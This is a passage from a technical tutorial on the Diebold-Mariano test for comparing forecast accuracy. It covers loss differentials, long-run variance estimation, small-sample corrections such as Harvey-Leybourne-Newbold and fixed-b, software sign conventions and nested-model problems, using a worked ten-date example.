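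Meese and Rogoff (1985) later loosened this restriction in *Was It Real?*, keeping the sums and differences but using a standard error that allows for overlap. With data up to 1984, some of the structural models now had lower RMSEs than the random walk. Hardly any of the gains were significant, and the clearest was for the mark against the pound one month ahead. They cautioned that nobody had checked the new statistic by simulation, and that long-horizon forecasts are typically biased, which breaks the link between the covariance and the mean squared errors.

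Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, dropped the sums and differences and worked with the losses directly. Their test works with almost any loss function, including asymmetric ones, and allows errors to be biased, non-normal, and correlated both over time and between the two methods. *Econometrica* rejected the paper with a quarter-page report that, as Diebold recalls, expressed bewilderment that anyone would care about the subject. The *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics* published it in 1995.

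### The procedure

1. Choose a loss function, ideally the one that matters to whoever will use the forecasts, before looking at the results.
2. At each date in the evaluation sample, subtract the model's loss from the benchmark's to get the loss differential, $d_t$.
3. State the null hypothesis that the expected differential is zero, $E(d_t) = 0$.
4. Compute the average differential, $\bar{d}$, and its standard error.
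5. Divide the average by the standard error and compare the result with a standard normal distribution.

In symbols, with P forecasts, the statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\widehat{LRV}/P}}$$

where $\widehat{LRV}$ is an estimate of the long-run variance of the differentials, meaning their variance plus twice the sum of their autocovariances. For one-step forecasts researchers often leave out the autocovariances and use the ordinary variance, as the example does here. Longer horizons need the full version, and estimating it is the hardest part of the test.

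The table gives the differentials for squared error and for the log predictive likelihood. The likelihoods are computed from normal densities with standard deviations of 0.45 for the random walk and 0.35 for the model.

| Date | Random walk squared error | Model squared error | Differential | Log score differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.00 | −0.007 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.487 |
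| 3 | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.09 | −0.374 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.309 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.487 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.05 | −0.017 |
| 7 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.487 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.05 | −0.017 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.487 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.279 |
| Mean | 0.204 | 0.133 | 0.071 | 0.212 |

For squared error, the mean differential is 0.071 and the variance, calculated with a divisor of 10, is 0.012849. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.012849/10} = 0.0358$, so the statistic is 0.071/0.0358 = 1.98. A standard normal variable lies at least that far from zero 4.8% of the time, so the gain is just significant at the 5% level. This result is fragile, because the normal approximation is poor with ten observations and corrections for short samples push the p-value above 0.05.

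The statistic of 1.98 depends on both the average size of the model's gains and how steady they were. If the model had tied with the random walk at nine dates and gained the whole 0.71 at the tenth, the average would still be 0.071, but the statistic would be only 1.05. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) treats the statistic as a risk-adjusted measure of forecasting gains, which is lower when the gains are more variable or persistent. It also notes that the long-run variance treats good and bad surprises alike. If the gain at date 2 had been 2.0 instead of 0.20, the average would have more than tripled, but the statistic would have fallen to 1.34.

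Diebold calls the test "almost embarrassingly" simple, since it amounts to testing whether the mean of a series is zero. Regressing the differentials on a constant gives the same statistic if the regression uses the same standard error. The regression can then include other variables that might explain when the model does better, such as a recession indicator. In the example, the average differential was 0.166 at the five dates when the previous value was at least 0.4 away from 2.0, and −0.024 at the other five. The model's gains came when the series was far from its mean, which makes sense because the model predicts a return to the mean. However, a researcher who searches for such splits after seeing the differentials will usually find one, so there should be a reason for choosing the explanatory variable.

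### What the test assumes

The test puts its conditions on the differentials instead of the errors. Diebold requires them to be covariance stationary, meaning that they have a constant mean, a constant and finite variance, and a covariance between any two that depends only on how far apart they are in time. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, add that the series must have short memory, so that dependence between distant dates fades quickly. Shin and Schor also list a positive long-run variance, which the test needs for a valid denominator.

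These conditions leave room for every feature of the errors that defeated the older test:

- A biased method has a higher average loss, and that is part of what the comparison should count against it.
- Squared errors are skewed even when the errors themselves are normal, but the average of many differentials is close to normal by the central limit theorem.
- Correlation over time is handled by the autocovariances in the long-run variance.

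Pairing the two forecasts by date often lowers the standard error. Forecasts of the same outcome tend to miss on the same dates, and taking the difference at each date removes much of that shared variation. In the example, the two sets of squared errors have a correlation of 0.56. Treating them as independent samples would give a standard error of 0.047 and a statistic of 1.51 instead of 1.98.

Diebold uses a similar argument to defend the stationarity assumption. Losses may drift upwards for years as a series becomes more volatile, but if both methods' losses contain the same drifting component, it cancels from the differential. With squared errors the cancellation is usually incomplete. Suppose both methods miss by a common shock s plus small errors of their own, a for the benchmark and b for the model. The differential is then

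$$(s+a)^2 - (s+b)^2 = 2s(a-b) + a^2 - b^2$$

The large term $s^2$ disappears, but $2s(a-b)$ remains, so the differentials still become more variable when the shocks grow. That is why the surprise at date 11 produced a differential of −0.61, three times the size of any before it, even though it hit both methods almost equally.

Diebold recommends checking the assumption by plotting the differentials, examining their autocorrelations, and testing for trends, breaks and unit roots. The example's differentials alternate between high and low, with a first autocorrelation of −0.71, so even here the ordinary variance may be a poor substitute for the long-run variance.

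Positive autocorrelation is more common and more dangerous, because it makes the ordinary standard error too small. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) reports autocorrelations for the loss differentials between a rolling-average benchmark and a first-order autoregression. One step ahead, the first four were 0.85, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.39. Those four alone make the long-run variance 5.8 times the ordinary variance and the standard error 2.4 times as large, so a naive statistic of 4 would fall to about 1.7 after correction. The dependence changed with the benchmark, and a forecast whose own losses had little autocorrelation could still produce persistent differentials. A slow-moving benchmark stays too high or too low for long stretches, so it does worse than the same rival for many periods in a row.

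### Log scores and other losses

The test works the same way for density forecasts, except that the differential is the model's log score minus the benchmark's. In the example, the differential has a mean of 0.212, a variance of 0.0813 and a standard error of 0.090, which gives a statistic of 2.35 and a p-value of 0.019. The forecast densities' standard deviations, 0.45 and 0.35, are close to the RMSEs over the same ten dates. No forecaster would have known those RMSEs in advance, so a real test would probably give a less clear-cut result.

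Amisano and Giacomini (2007) developed this version in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, and many papers call it the Amisano-Giacomini test. It covers forecasts from both Bayesian and classical estimation. Their statistic allows a weight at each date, so a researcher can focus on part of the distribution, and equal weights give the test above. Weights that single out extreme outcomes again favour forecasters who always predict disaster, so a researcher interested in the tails should instead use differentials of the censored likelihood in the same formula.

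The test compares competing forecasts, while a calibration check judges each one on its own. For forecasts of stock-market volatility, *Modelling and Forecasting the Realized Range Conditional Quantiles* (2014) checks the calibration of each sequence of densities with a test by Jeremy Berkowitz and ranks competing sequences with the Amisano-Giacomini test.

The test works the same way with any other score. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) applied it to seven-day forecasts of earthquake numbers in Italy, using a score suited to counts. Because the forecast periods overlap, the paper allowed for correlation between score differences up to six days apart. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2020) adapted the test to a score that penalises errors on one side of the outcome more heavily.

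The result holds only for the loss that the researcher tested. In the example:

| Loss | Model's density | Mean differential | Statistic | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | not used | 0.071 | 1.98 | 0.048 |
| Absolute error | not used | 0.070 | 1.74 | 0.081 |
| Log score | standard deviation 0.35 | 0.212 | 2.35 | 0.019 |
| Log score | standard deviation 0.20 | −0.348 | −1.70 | 0.089 |

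The model's point forecasts are identical in all four rows. Reporting only the row with the lowest p-value hides the other comparisons, so researchers should choose the loss function at the start.

Diebold and Lopez also describe a sign test, which counts how often the model had the smaller loss. It is exact in small samples if the differentials are independent. The model had the smaller loss on six of the nine dates that were not ties, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.51. The sign test ignores the size of the differentials, and its null hypothesis is that their median is zero, not their mean. The two can differ widely, as in the comparison with the rolling average, where the mean differential was 0.835 and the median 0.261 because a minority of dates supplied most of the gain.

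### One-sided and two-sided tests

A two-sided test rejects the null hypothesis if either method is clearly better. At the 5% level, this requires a statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96. A one-sided test rejects only if the model is clearly better than the random walk, which requires a statistic above 1.645 at the same level. It suits a researcher who would keep using the random walk unless the model were better.

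When the statistic has the expected sign, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one. For absolute error in the example, the one-sided p-value is 0.040 and the two-sided one is 0.081, so a researcher who chooses between the tests after seeing the statistic can decide whether the result is significant at the 5% level. If the model has the higher average loss, the statistic is negative and the one-sided p-value exceeds 0.5. This formalizes Meese and Rogoff's argument that a model with a higher RMSE than the random walk cannot be significantly better.

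### Which method a positive statistic favours

The Diebold-Mariano test has no built-in benchmark, so the sign of its statistic depends on the order of subtraction and is easy to misread. *Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026) subtracts the new model's squared error from that of a first-order autoregression, so a positive statistic favours the new model. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), who forecast the S&P 500 one day ahead with averages of ten neural networks, subtract in the opposite order.

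| Forecast | RMSE (index points) | Mean differential, as published | Statistic, as published | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last closing price | 53.16 | | | |
| LSTM networks | 53.90 | +79.5 | +1.35 | 0.178 |
| Recurrent networks | 53.71 | +58.5 | +1.15 | 0.250 |

(An LSTM is a recurrent network designed to retain information over longer stretches of a series.) Both statistics are positive and favour the no-change forecast. Subtracting the networks' loss from the benchmark's would reverse the signs, giving −1.35 and −1.15. A squared-error statistic always favours the method with the lower RMSE, so a reader can use the RMSEs to tell what the sign means.

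Software usually subtracts the second method's loss from the first's. The Python library statsmodels does this with two series of forecasts, and the R function dm.test, which Athanasopoulos and Kuroptev document in *Diebold-Mariano test for predictive accuracy*, does it with two series of errors. In both, a positive statistic favours the model if the random walk is entered first. The R function also accepts forecasts in place of errors and returns a meaningless answer without a warning.

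The options for one-sided tests are also easy to confuse. In dm.test, the alternative "greater" means that method 2 is more accurate, so it is the right choice when the model comes second. In another R function, DM.test, the alternatives describe the first forecast's accuracy, according to R Documentation's *Computes Diebold-Mariano Test for the Equal Predictive Accuracy*. The same hypothesis there is that the first forecast is less accurate. The statsmodels function has no option for direction, so its user has to check the sign of the statistic and halve the p-value.

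### When the test does not reject

A p-value of 0.178 means that a gap of this size would be unremarkable if the neural networks and the no-change forecast were equally accurate, but it does not show that they are. Sitaula and Opitz make the same point, attributing the result to a lack of statistical power over their 966 test days. They add that the networks provide no forecasting value beyond repeating the last price, at least none that this sample could detect. The sample could have missed a gain that investors would want.

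A rough calculation shows how easily. Suppose that a model's forecasts are the true expected values and that they reduce the random walk's mean squared error by a small fraction, $R^2$. If δ is the gap between the two forecasts and e is the model's error, the differential is $2\delta e + \delta^2$. Its mean is the average of $\delta^2$, or $R^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance, and its standard deviation is approximately $2\sqrt{R^2}\,\sigma^2$. Over P independent dates the expected statistic is therefore about

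$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{P \times R^2}$$

For daily stock returns, an $R^2$ of 1% would be a very good result. With 966 days, the expected Diebold-Mariano statistic is 1.55, and a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the gain only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,100 trading days, or more than twelve years.

Low power also makes rejections less reliable. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses the term "type III error" for rejecting equal accuracy in favour of the worse forecast. If the expected statistic is 1.55, this almost never happens. If it is 0.2, the two-sided test rejects about 5.5% of the time, and 28% of those rejections favour the worse forecast.

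### Reporting an interval for the difference

Diebold and Lopez observe that forecasters often want to know how much the expected losses differ, not just whether they do. The ingredients of the test already answer this. A 95% confidence interval for the expected differential is

$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96 \times \text{standard error}$$

For squared error in the example, this gives 0.071 ± 0.070, or 0.001 to 0.141. For the log score it gives 0.035 to 0.389, so the model's density at the outcome was between 4% and 48% higher on geometric average. Both intervals exclude zero, consistent with the two-sided tests, but with only ten observations they are too wide to estimate the size of the gain precisely.

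The case for intervals is even stronger if exact equality is implausible. *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (2025), which compares ways of forecasting many related series, argues that when forecasts come from estimated coefficients, the hypothesis of exactly equal errors normally has probability zero, so it constructs a confidence interval for the difference instead of a test.

With squared-error loss, the confidence interval is for the difference in mean squared errors, not in RMSEs. The RMSE is the square root of an average and has no value at a single date, so it can't be used to compute the loss differentials. The null hypothesis is the same either way, because two methods with equal mean squared errors have equal RMSEs. But the units differ. Sitaula and Opitz's differential of 79.5 is in squared index points and corresponds to an RMSE gap of 0.74 points.

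A researcher can convert the interval's endpoints to RMSE ratios by holding the random walk's mean squared error at its sample value, which is 0.204 in the example. Subtracting 0.001 and 0.141 from 0.204, taking square roots and dividing by the random walk's RMSE gives a range from 0.55 to just under 1, around the estimate of 0.807. The conversion is approximate because the random walk's error is also an estimate.

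For the S&P 500 study, the same steps give more information than the p-value. The standard error for the LSTM networks is 79.5/1.35, or about 59 squared points, which gives an interval for their mean squared error from 1.3% below the no-change forecast's to 6.9% above it. The interval rules out anything like the 30 to 40% cut in error that Sitaula and Opitz criticise other studies for reporting, but it doesn't rule out a 1% cut.

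A test that pools squared errors from several series can disagree with a table of average RMSEs, because the test averages squares and the table averages their roots. If a model has RMSEs of 1.0 and 7.5 on two series and the benchmark has 5.0 on both, the model has the lower average RMSE (4.25 against 5.0) but the higher average squared error (28.6 against 25), so the pooled test favours the benchmark. The wind-speed study pools the errors of all its weather stations and of horizons from one to ten steps. Because one storm can affect many stations and several overlapping forecasts, such a test needs a standard error that allows for correlation across stations and horizons as well as over time.

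## Estimating the variance in short samples and at long horizons

The ten-date example has so far used the ordinary variance of the differentials, but testing forecasts more than one period ahead requires an estimate of the long-run variance. In a short sample, that estimate can be so noisy that two reasonable ways of computing it lead to opposite conclusions about the same forecasts.

### Why overlapping forecasts are correlated

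Two h-step errors of the random walk forecast that are j periods apart share h − j one-period changes, so if the series is a true random walk, their correlation is (h − j)/h. At a twelve-month horizon, errors one month apart have a correlation of 0.92, and their squares have a correlation of 0.84 if the shocks are normal. Some of this correlation carries over to the loss differentials because the same shocks enter both methods' errors. If the loss differentials were as correlated as the random walk's squared errors, their long-run variance would be eight times their ordinary variance, and 120 monthly forecasts would carry about as much information about the mean loss differential as 15 independent ones.

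An optimal h-step forecast misses only because of shocks after its origin, so errors h or more periods apart have no shock in common. Diebold and Mariano built their estimator on this fact. It adds twice the first h − 1 autocovariances to the ordinary variance and stops there:

$$\widehat{LRV} = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j \qquad\qquad \hat\gamma_j = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=1}^{P-j}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t+j}-\bar d)$$

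In practice, loss differentials often stay correlated for longer than h − 1 periods, because the model and the random walk may not be optimal and large squared errors cluster in volatile times. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) compares the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the no-change forecast of US unemployment over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. For nowcasts, which are forecasts of the current quarter, the formula includes no autocovariances and the statistic was 2.83. But the differentials had a first autocorrelation of 0.67, mainly because the no-change errors were so persistent. Including the autocovariances reduced the statistic to 1.81, so the long-run variance was about 2.4 times the ordinary variance.

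### When the estimated variance is negative

The formula can also give a negative variance estimate, and the statistic is then undefined because it needs the square root. Suppose the squared-error differentials in the ten-date example came from two-step forecasts. Their ordinary variance is 0.01285 and their lag-one autocovariance is −0.00912, so the estimate is 0.01285 − 2 × 0.00912 = −0.0054. The sample's first autocorrelation is −0.71, but the formula assumes that each differential is correlated only with its immediate neighbours, and in such a series the first autocorrelation must lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

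Triangular weights, also called the Bartlett kernel, prevent this. They multiply the autocovariance at lag j by 1 − j/M, where M is the bandwidth, so distant lags count for less and the total is never negative. Some papers and programs instead report the last lag included, M − 1, as the bandwidth. With M = 2, the lag-one weight is one half, the variance is 0.0037, and the statistic is 3.68 instead of 1.98.

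That jump in the statistic is suspect. If the series followed the model's equation with normal shocks, the first autocorrelation of the one-step differentials would be about −0.18, because a shock that pushes the series away from its mean hurts the model's relative accuracy at that date and gives it a bigger advantage at the next. An autocorrelation of that size would have raised the statistic to only about 2.2. Most of the remaining increase is noise, because the autocovariance is estimated from only nine pairs of dates.

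Negative variance estimates are common in short samples. In simulations with uncorrelated forecast errors at horizon six, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found them 42% of the time with eight forecasts, 22% with 16 and under 2% with 64. They also list published studies that ran the Diebold-Mariano test on fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six or more.

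Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and the rejection automatic. With 16 forecasts at horizon six, a test meant to reject a true null hypothesis 10% of the time then rejected it 34% of the time. Counting a negative estimate as a failure to reject lowered that rate to 12%, but the test can then miss real differences. After adjustment for false rejections, it detected a large gap in accuracy 44% of the time, against 63% for a method that never produces a negative variance estimate.

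### The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction

Even a positive estimate tends to be too small, because the autocovariances measure deviations from the sample mean, which always sits closer to the data than the true mean does. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction that most applied papers now use. It shrinks the statistic and compares it with a Student t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom instead of a normal one:

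$$DM^* = DM \times \sqrt{\frac{P + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

At h = 1 the factor is $\sqrt{(P-1)/P}$, and the procedure is the ordinary t-test of whether a mean is zero. In the example the factor is 0.949, which reduces the squared-error statistic from 1.98 to 1.88 and the log-score statistic from 2.35 to 2.23. With nine degrees of freedom the two-sided 5% critical value is 2.262, so neither result is significant at that level. The p-values are 0.093 and 0.053, compared with 0.048 and 0.019 for the unadjusted statistics under the normal distribution.

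The factor matters more at long horizons. With 75 forecasts twelve steps ahead, it is 0.85. It corrects only the bias of the variance estimate and cannot fix a negative estimate. The estimate also gets noisier with each autocovariance added, and a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom allows for far less noise than the estimate has.

### Wide bandwidths and larger critical values

Widening the bandwidth captures more of the autocovariances that matter but also includes more that are badly estimated. Standard theory assumes a sample so long that the estimated variance equals the true one. Fixed-smoothing inference instead treats the estimated variance in the statistic's denominator as random. The resulting distribution has fatter tails than the normal, so the critical values are larger.

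Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang developed one version, called fixed-b, in 2005. It holds the bandwidth at a fixed fraction of the sample, b = M/P. For triangular weights the two-sided 5% critical value is approximately

$$q(b) = 1.96 + 2.9694\,b + 0.4160\,b^2 - 0.5324\,b^3$$

At b = 0 the critical value is the usual 1.96. Shin and Schor use a bandwidth of $M = 1.3\sqrt{P}$, rounded up. Lazarus and colleagues designed this rule in 2018 to balance false rejections against lost power.

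Coroneo and Iacone also use a version called fixed-m. It starts from the periodogram, which splits the variation of a series among cycles of different lengths. The long-run variance depends on the slowest cycles, so the estimator averages the periodogram, $I(\lambda_j)$, over the m lowest frequencies:

$$\widehat{LRV} = \frac{2\pi}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} I(\lambda_j) \qquad\qquad \lambda_j = \frac{2\pi j}{P}$$

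Each of the m frequencies contributes two independent terms, a sine and a cosine, so the statistic follows a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. They recommend setting m to the cube root of P, rounded down.

| Forecasts (P) | Bandwidth M | Fixed-b critical value | Frequencies m | Fixed-m critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 2.64 | 3 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 13 | 2.35 | 4 | 2.31 |
| 200 | 19 | 2.25 | 5 | 2.23 |
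| 400 | 26 | 2.15 | 7 | 2.14 |

Neither version makes the test reliable with ten observations. In the example, the rule gives M = 5 and the critical value rises to 3.48, but the statistic also rises, to 4.89, because the differentials happened to alternate.

### A nowcast that passes three tests and fails four

Shin and Schor applied seven versions of the test to compare the survey's nowcasts of US output growth with no-change forecasts from 2007 to 2016. All seven use the same 40 loss differentials, and the critical values are for a two-sided 5% test.

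| Version | Statistic | Critical value | Rejects equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Triangular weights, M = 4, normal | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Triangular weights, M = 9, fixed-b | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Cosine terms, t distribution | 1.83 | 2.78 | No |
| Periodogram, fixed-m | 1.98 | 2.45 | No |
| Means of five blocks, t distribution | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

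(The cosine version resembles the periodogram one. The last version splits the sample into five consecutive blocks and runs a t-test on the five block averages.)

The third and fourth rows have almost the same statistic, so whether each test rejects depends on its critical value. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing results when the versions disagree, and suggest that the standard tests reject here because they reject too often in short samples. That is reasonable, but the tests disagree less than the last column suggests, since three of the four alternatives also reject at the 10% level. The survey forecasts were probably more accurate in that decade, but 40 quarters are too few to establish this at the 5% level.

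### How often each version rejects by mistake

Simulations can show which versions are reliable, because the researcher knows whether the null hypothesis is true. Shin and Schor compared a forecast that is always zero with the average of recent observations. They set the true mean of the series so that ignoring it caused exactly as much error as estimating it, which makes the two methods equally accurate. Each cell below gives the percentage of samples in which a 5% test rejected the null, averaged over four estimation window lengths with 5,000 samples each.

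| Version | 75 forecasts, h = 1 | 75 forecasts, h = 3 | 75 forecasts, h = 12 | 1,000 forecasts, h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.7 | 6.1 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 4.2 | 4.8 | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Triangular, narrow, normal | 5.9 | 8.7 | 12.7 | 5.5 |
| Triangular, wide, normal | 9.9 | 10.6 | 11.8 | 5.0 |
| Triangular, wide, fixed-b | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

In this design, the original test causes no problem one step ahead. Twelve steps ahead with 75 forecasts, it rejects a true null hypothesis 16% of the time, against 5.2% for the fixed-b version. The two wide-bandwidth rows use the same statistic, so the gap between them comes from the larger critical values. At short horizons, widening the bandwidth but keeping the critical value of 1.96 produces more false rejections than leaving the bandwidth narrow.

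In a second design, the differentials were correlated for exactly h − 1 periods, as the original formula assumes. The original test still rejected 15.5% of the time at horizon twelve, so most of the over-rejection comes from estimating eleven autocovariances on 75 observations, and only a little from omitting those at longer lags. In the first design, with 25 forecasts at horizon twelve, the original test rejected about 35% of the time and even the fixed-b version rejected about 8%.

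To check whether larger critical values reduce power, Shin and Schor adjusted each version's critical value until it rejected a true null exactly 5% of the time, and then made one method better than the other. With 75 forecasts, the fixed-b version detected the difference 12.7% of the time at horizon one and 6.8% at horizon twelve, compared with 8.6% and 6.6% for the original test. Most of the original test's apparent power at long horizons therefore comes from rejecting too often even when the null is true.

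These figures, about 6 to 13% for the main versions, are barely above the 5% that rejecting at random one time in twenty would achieve. They are low because the gap is small. At horizon one, the better method's mean squared error was only about 3% lower, about the size of many published gains. With 1,000 forecasts, the fixed-b test detected the same gap 81% of the time. The rough formula $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{P \times R^2}$ is consistent with these rates, giving expected statistics of 0.75 for 75 forecasts and 2.7 for 1,000.

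### Strong dependence and naive benchmarks

Every method so far assumes that the correlation between differentials fades quickly compared with the length of the sample. Naive benchmarks often break this assumption, as the rolling average of inflation did. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone analyze the test when the differentials behave almost like a random walk. If the bandwidth is narrow, the statistic grows without limit as the sample lengthens, even when the forecasts are equally accurate. A wide bandwidth keeps the statistic bounded even when their accuracy differs, so a longer sample does not ensure that the test detects the difference.

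Their simulations show both problems at a realistic sample size. One forecast used a predictor correctly but omitted the constant, and the other used only the constant. A more persistent predictor made the differentials more persistent. The table gives rejection rates for a 5% test on 50 forecasts, using triangular weights with M = 7 and fixed-b critical values.

| Persistence of the predictor | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
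|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate | 5.2% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 15.5% | 38.0% |
| One method better | 81.7% | 48.2% | 12.0% | 9.3% | 34.3% |

The gap in expected loss is the same across the second row. At a persistence of 0.85, the test rejected more often when the methods were equally accurate than when one was better. False rejections are just as frequent in the rightmost column, so the 34.3% there does not mean that the test has regained power.

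Their application shows the loss of power in real data. Over 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020, a first-order autoregression forecast euro-area inflation one quarter ahead with a mean squared error of 0.135, against 0.970 for a ten-year rolling average. Despite this 86% reduction, the fixed-m test gave a statistic of 2.09 with three frequencies, significant only at the 10% level, and 1.74 with two, not significant even at that level. The loss differentials were so persistent that the sample held only a few separate episodes for comparing the two forecasts, which is why a poor benchmark can be harder to beat significantly than a good one.

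Kruse, Leschinski and Will (2016), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory*, study a related case, in which the autocorrelations of the loss differential die out so slowly that their sum is infinite. They show that biased forecasts are especially prone to this long memory. Squaring an error that contains a constant bias produces a term equal to twice the bias times the rest of the error, and this term carries the error's full persistence into the differential. Without bias, only squares and products of the persistent series remain, and these have shorter memory. In forecasts of the volatility of US shares, the usual tests, including fixed-b, found a significant gain from adding option prices to the model, but tests that allowed for long memory mostly did not. The long-memory tests need thousands of observations, so they are of little use with quarterly data.

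### A default and a bandwidth check

For forecasts more than one step ahead, triangular weights with $M = 1.3\sqrt{P}$ and the fixed-b critical value are a sensible default. With fewer than about 30 forecasts, the fixed-m version is safer, since Harvey and colleagues found that it kept false rejections near their intended rate with as few as 16 forecasts at horizon six.

For one-step-ahead forecasts, Harvey and colleagues recommend the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold version, which had more power than the fixed-m test in their simulations (82% against 66% with 16 forecasts). Those simulations had no autocorrelation at horizon one, but the unemployment nowcasts show that real differentials can be strongly autocorrelated. The recommendation holds if the autocorrelations of the differentials are close to zero; otherwise the default for longer horizons applies.

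The autocorrelations are worth checking in any case, because in short samples the unit root test that Diebold also recommends often fails to reject a unit root that isn't there. In a sample of 50, a first autocorrelation above about 0.8 is enough reason to doubt the p-value of the Diebold-Mariano test. In the 2021 version of *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, the fixed-m test rejected a true null 17.5% of the time when the differentials followed a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.85. No choice of bandwidth fixes this, nor does any help if the differentials have infinite variance. The researcher can still report the loss difference and plot it over time, without relying on the p-value.

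Where the dependence is milder, the remaining check is to repeat the test over a range of bandwidths, using the matching critical value each time. The Plot_Tradeoff function in Shin and Schor's package does this and also estimates the false rejections and lost power at each bandwidth. For the output nowcasts, the fixed-b test rejects only at M = 1, 2 and 3. For the survey's four-quarter forecasts of unemployment between 1987 and 1996, it rejects at every bandwidth tried. A table with room for one line could report the nowcast result as a statistic of 2.26 against a critical value of 2.64 at M = 9, with rejection only for M of 3 or less.

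## Testing estimated models that contain the random walk

The survey forecasts in the last comparison came from people, not from a model with estimated coefficients. Most new methods do have estimated coefficients, and many of them turn into the random walk when some of those coefficients are zero. The model in the ten-date example has this property. As an equation for the change in the series, it is

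$$y_t - y_{t-1} = c + b\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

with c = 1 and b = −0.5, and setting both to zero gives the random walk. The two are nested models, meaning that one is a special case of the other. A regression of exchange-rate changes on interest rates also nests the random walk. Survey forecasts and the forward rate do not, because they have no coefficients to set to zero.

The coefficients in the example were fixed before date 1, so the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test applied. Suppose instead that a researcher had estimated them on earlier data.

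### Why the usual test breaks down

Let g be the gap between the two forecasts, the model's minus the random walk's, and let e be the random walk's error. The model's error is then e − g, and the squared-error differential is

$$d = e^2 - (e-g)^2 = 2eg - g^2$$

If the random walk is true, e is unpredictable at the forecast origin, when g is already known. The expected value of 2eg is therefore zero, and the expected differential is minus the average of $g^2$. This gap comes only from the noise in estimating coefficients whose true values are zero, and it always biases the comparison towards the random walk.

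As the estimation sample grows, the estimates approach zero and the two forecasts converge. The mean and the variance of the differentials both shrink towards zero, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic becomes a ratio of two vanishing quantities. The ratio still settles on a distribution, but it is not normal and lies mostly below zero. For k extra coefficients on stable predictors and a rolling window of R observations, the average of $g^2$ is about $k\sigma^2/R$, which puts the centre of the statistic at roughly

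$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{kP/R}$$

Suppose the random walk is true and the model adds three coefficients, estimated on a window of 100 observations. Over 300 forecasts, the Diebold-Mariano statistic for squared errors then has a mean of about −1.5. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a value above +1.645 to favour the model, so it will almost never do so.

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, simulated 48 settings in which the smaller model was true. A one-sided test meant to reject 10% of the time had a median rejection rate of 0.8%. A test that rejects a true null so rarely will also miss many real improvements.

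### True coefficients or actual forecasts

Before correcting the test, a researcher has to choose between two hypotheses. The first is that the two models would be equally accurate if the forecaster knew their true coefficients. For nested models, this means that the extra coefficients are zero. The second is that the models' actual forecasts, including the effects of estimation error, are equally accurate.

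The answers can differ. On the slowly reverting series with a coefficient of 0.98, an autoregression forecasts slightly better than the random walk with its true coefficients, but slightly worse when the researcher has only 100 observations to estimate them. Someone testing an economic theory would want to know that the coefficient is not 1, but someone who needs a forecast next month should use the random walk. Todd Clark similarly wrote in the *Clark-McCracken test* thread on Estima's software forum that if the smaller model is the true one, it should forecast better in a finite sample and is the one to use.

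### Tests at the true coefficients

Kenneth West worked out in 1996 how estimation error affects the test when the models are not nested. As Clark and McCracken explain, he added two terms to the long-run variance of the differentials, one for the variance of the coefficient estimates and one for their covariance with the differentials. The weight on the estimation variance depends on the estimation window. When the evaluation sample (P) and the estimation sample (R) are the same length, the weight is 0.61 for an expanding window, 0.67 for a rolling one and 1 for a fixed one. At P/R = 0.1, all three weights are at most 0.1, so the correction matters little when P is small relative to R.

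Both extra terms also vanish if the researcher estimates by least squares and scores by squared error, so the ordinary Diebold-Mariano test needs no correction. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise squared error, and near that minimum a small change in the coefficients has almost no effect on the expected loss. The test may need a correction if the researcher estimates by least squares but scores by absolute error.

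West's theory requires a positive variance at the true coefficients, which rules out nested models, because their errors there are identical. Clark and McCracken derived the distributions for that case in a series of papers from 2001. One of their statistics, MSE-F, replaces the vanishing standard error with the model's mean squared error:

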